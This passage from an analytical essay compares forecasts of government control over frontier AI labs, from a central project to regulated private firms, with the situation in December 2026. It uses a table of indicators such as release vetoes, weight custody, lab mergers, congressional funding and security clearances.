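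Expert surveys can go wrong in the same way if they don't define "nationalization". An expert who thinks of the Atomic Energy Act will give a much lower probability than one who thinks of the Fable 5 order.

### Observations that would separate the forecasts

Some events would fit one of these forecasts much better than the others. The table compares what four of the forecasts imply with the situation in December 2026. Some entries are inferences, because the forecasts don't cover every point.

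| Observation | Central project | Soft nationalization or staged escalation | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Regulated private firms | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can veto a release? | Officials | Officials, at least for dangerous models | A committee of company leaders and officials | The company | The company, although officials cut off foreign access to two models in June |
| Who holds the weights? | The government, or contractors under its guard | The labs, with copies on classified systems | OpenBrain, under heavy government security | The labs | The labs, with some models also on classified systems |
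| Do the leading labs merge? | Probably | No | Yes | No | No |
| Does Congress fund a frontier training run? | Yes | Probably not | Not necessarily | No | No, only much smaller scientific programmes |
| Do staff need security clearances? | Nearly all researchers | Those in sensitive jobs | Probably most researchers | Only for classified contracts | No general requirement |

The last column seems closest to the forecast of regulated private firms, though the federal rules are still mostly voluntary. This match is weaker evidence than it appears, because all of these forecasts start with private labs and most expect the biggest changes when AI is more capable. Changes during 2027 and 2028 will be better evidence than the position at the end of 2026.

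A law that let officials block releases would probably be the earliest useful sign. It would count against the forecast that labs will keep making all their own decisions, but it would fit both soft nationalization and the early steps towards a central project. Money from Congress for a frontier training run would be much stronger evidence of a central project, since a government that only regulates labs or buys their products doesn't need to fund one. A merger would be harder to interpret, because two labs might combine if one was running out of money. It would matter whether officials had arranged the deal and who controlled the new company.

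Security clearances at a lab are evidence for the nationalization forecast only if they spread beyond classified contracts. A lab that needs them for fifty people working with the NSA is behaving like any other defence supplier. If the government required them for everyone who trains the lab's main commercial model, it could decide who works on that model. That would be hard to explain as ordinary regulation, even if the lab's owners and products stayed the same.
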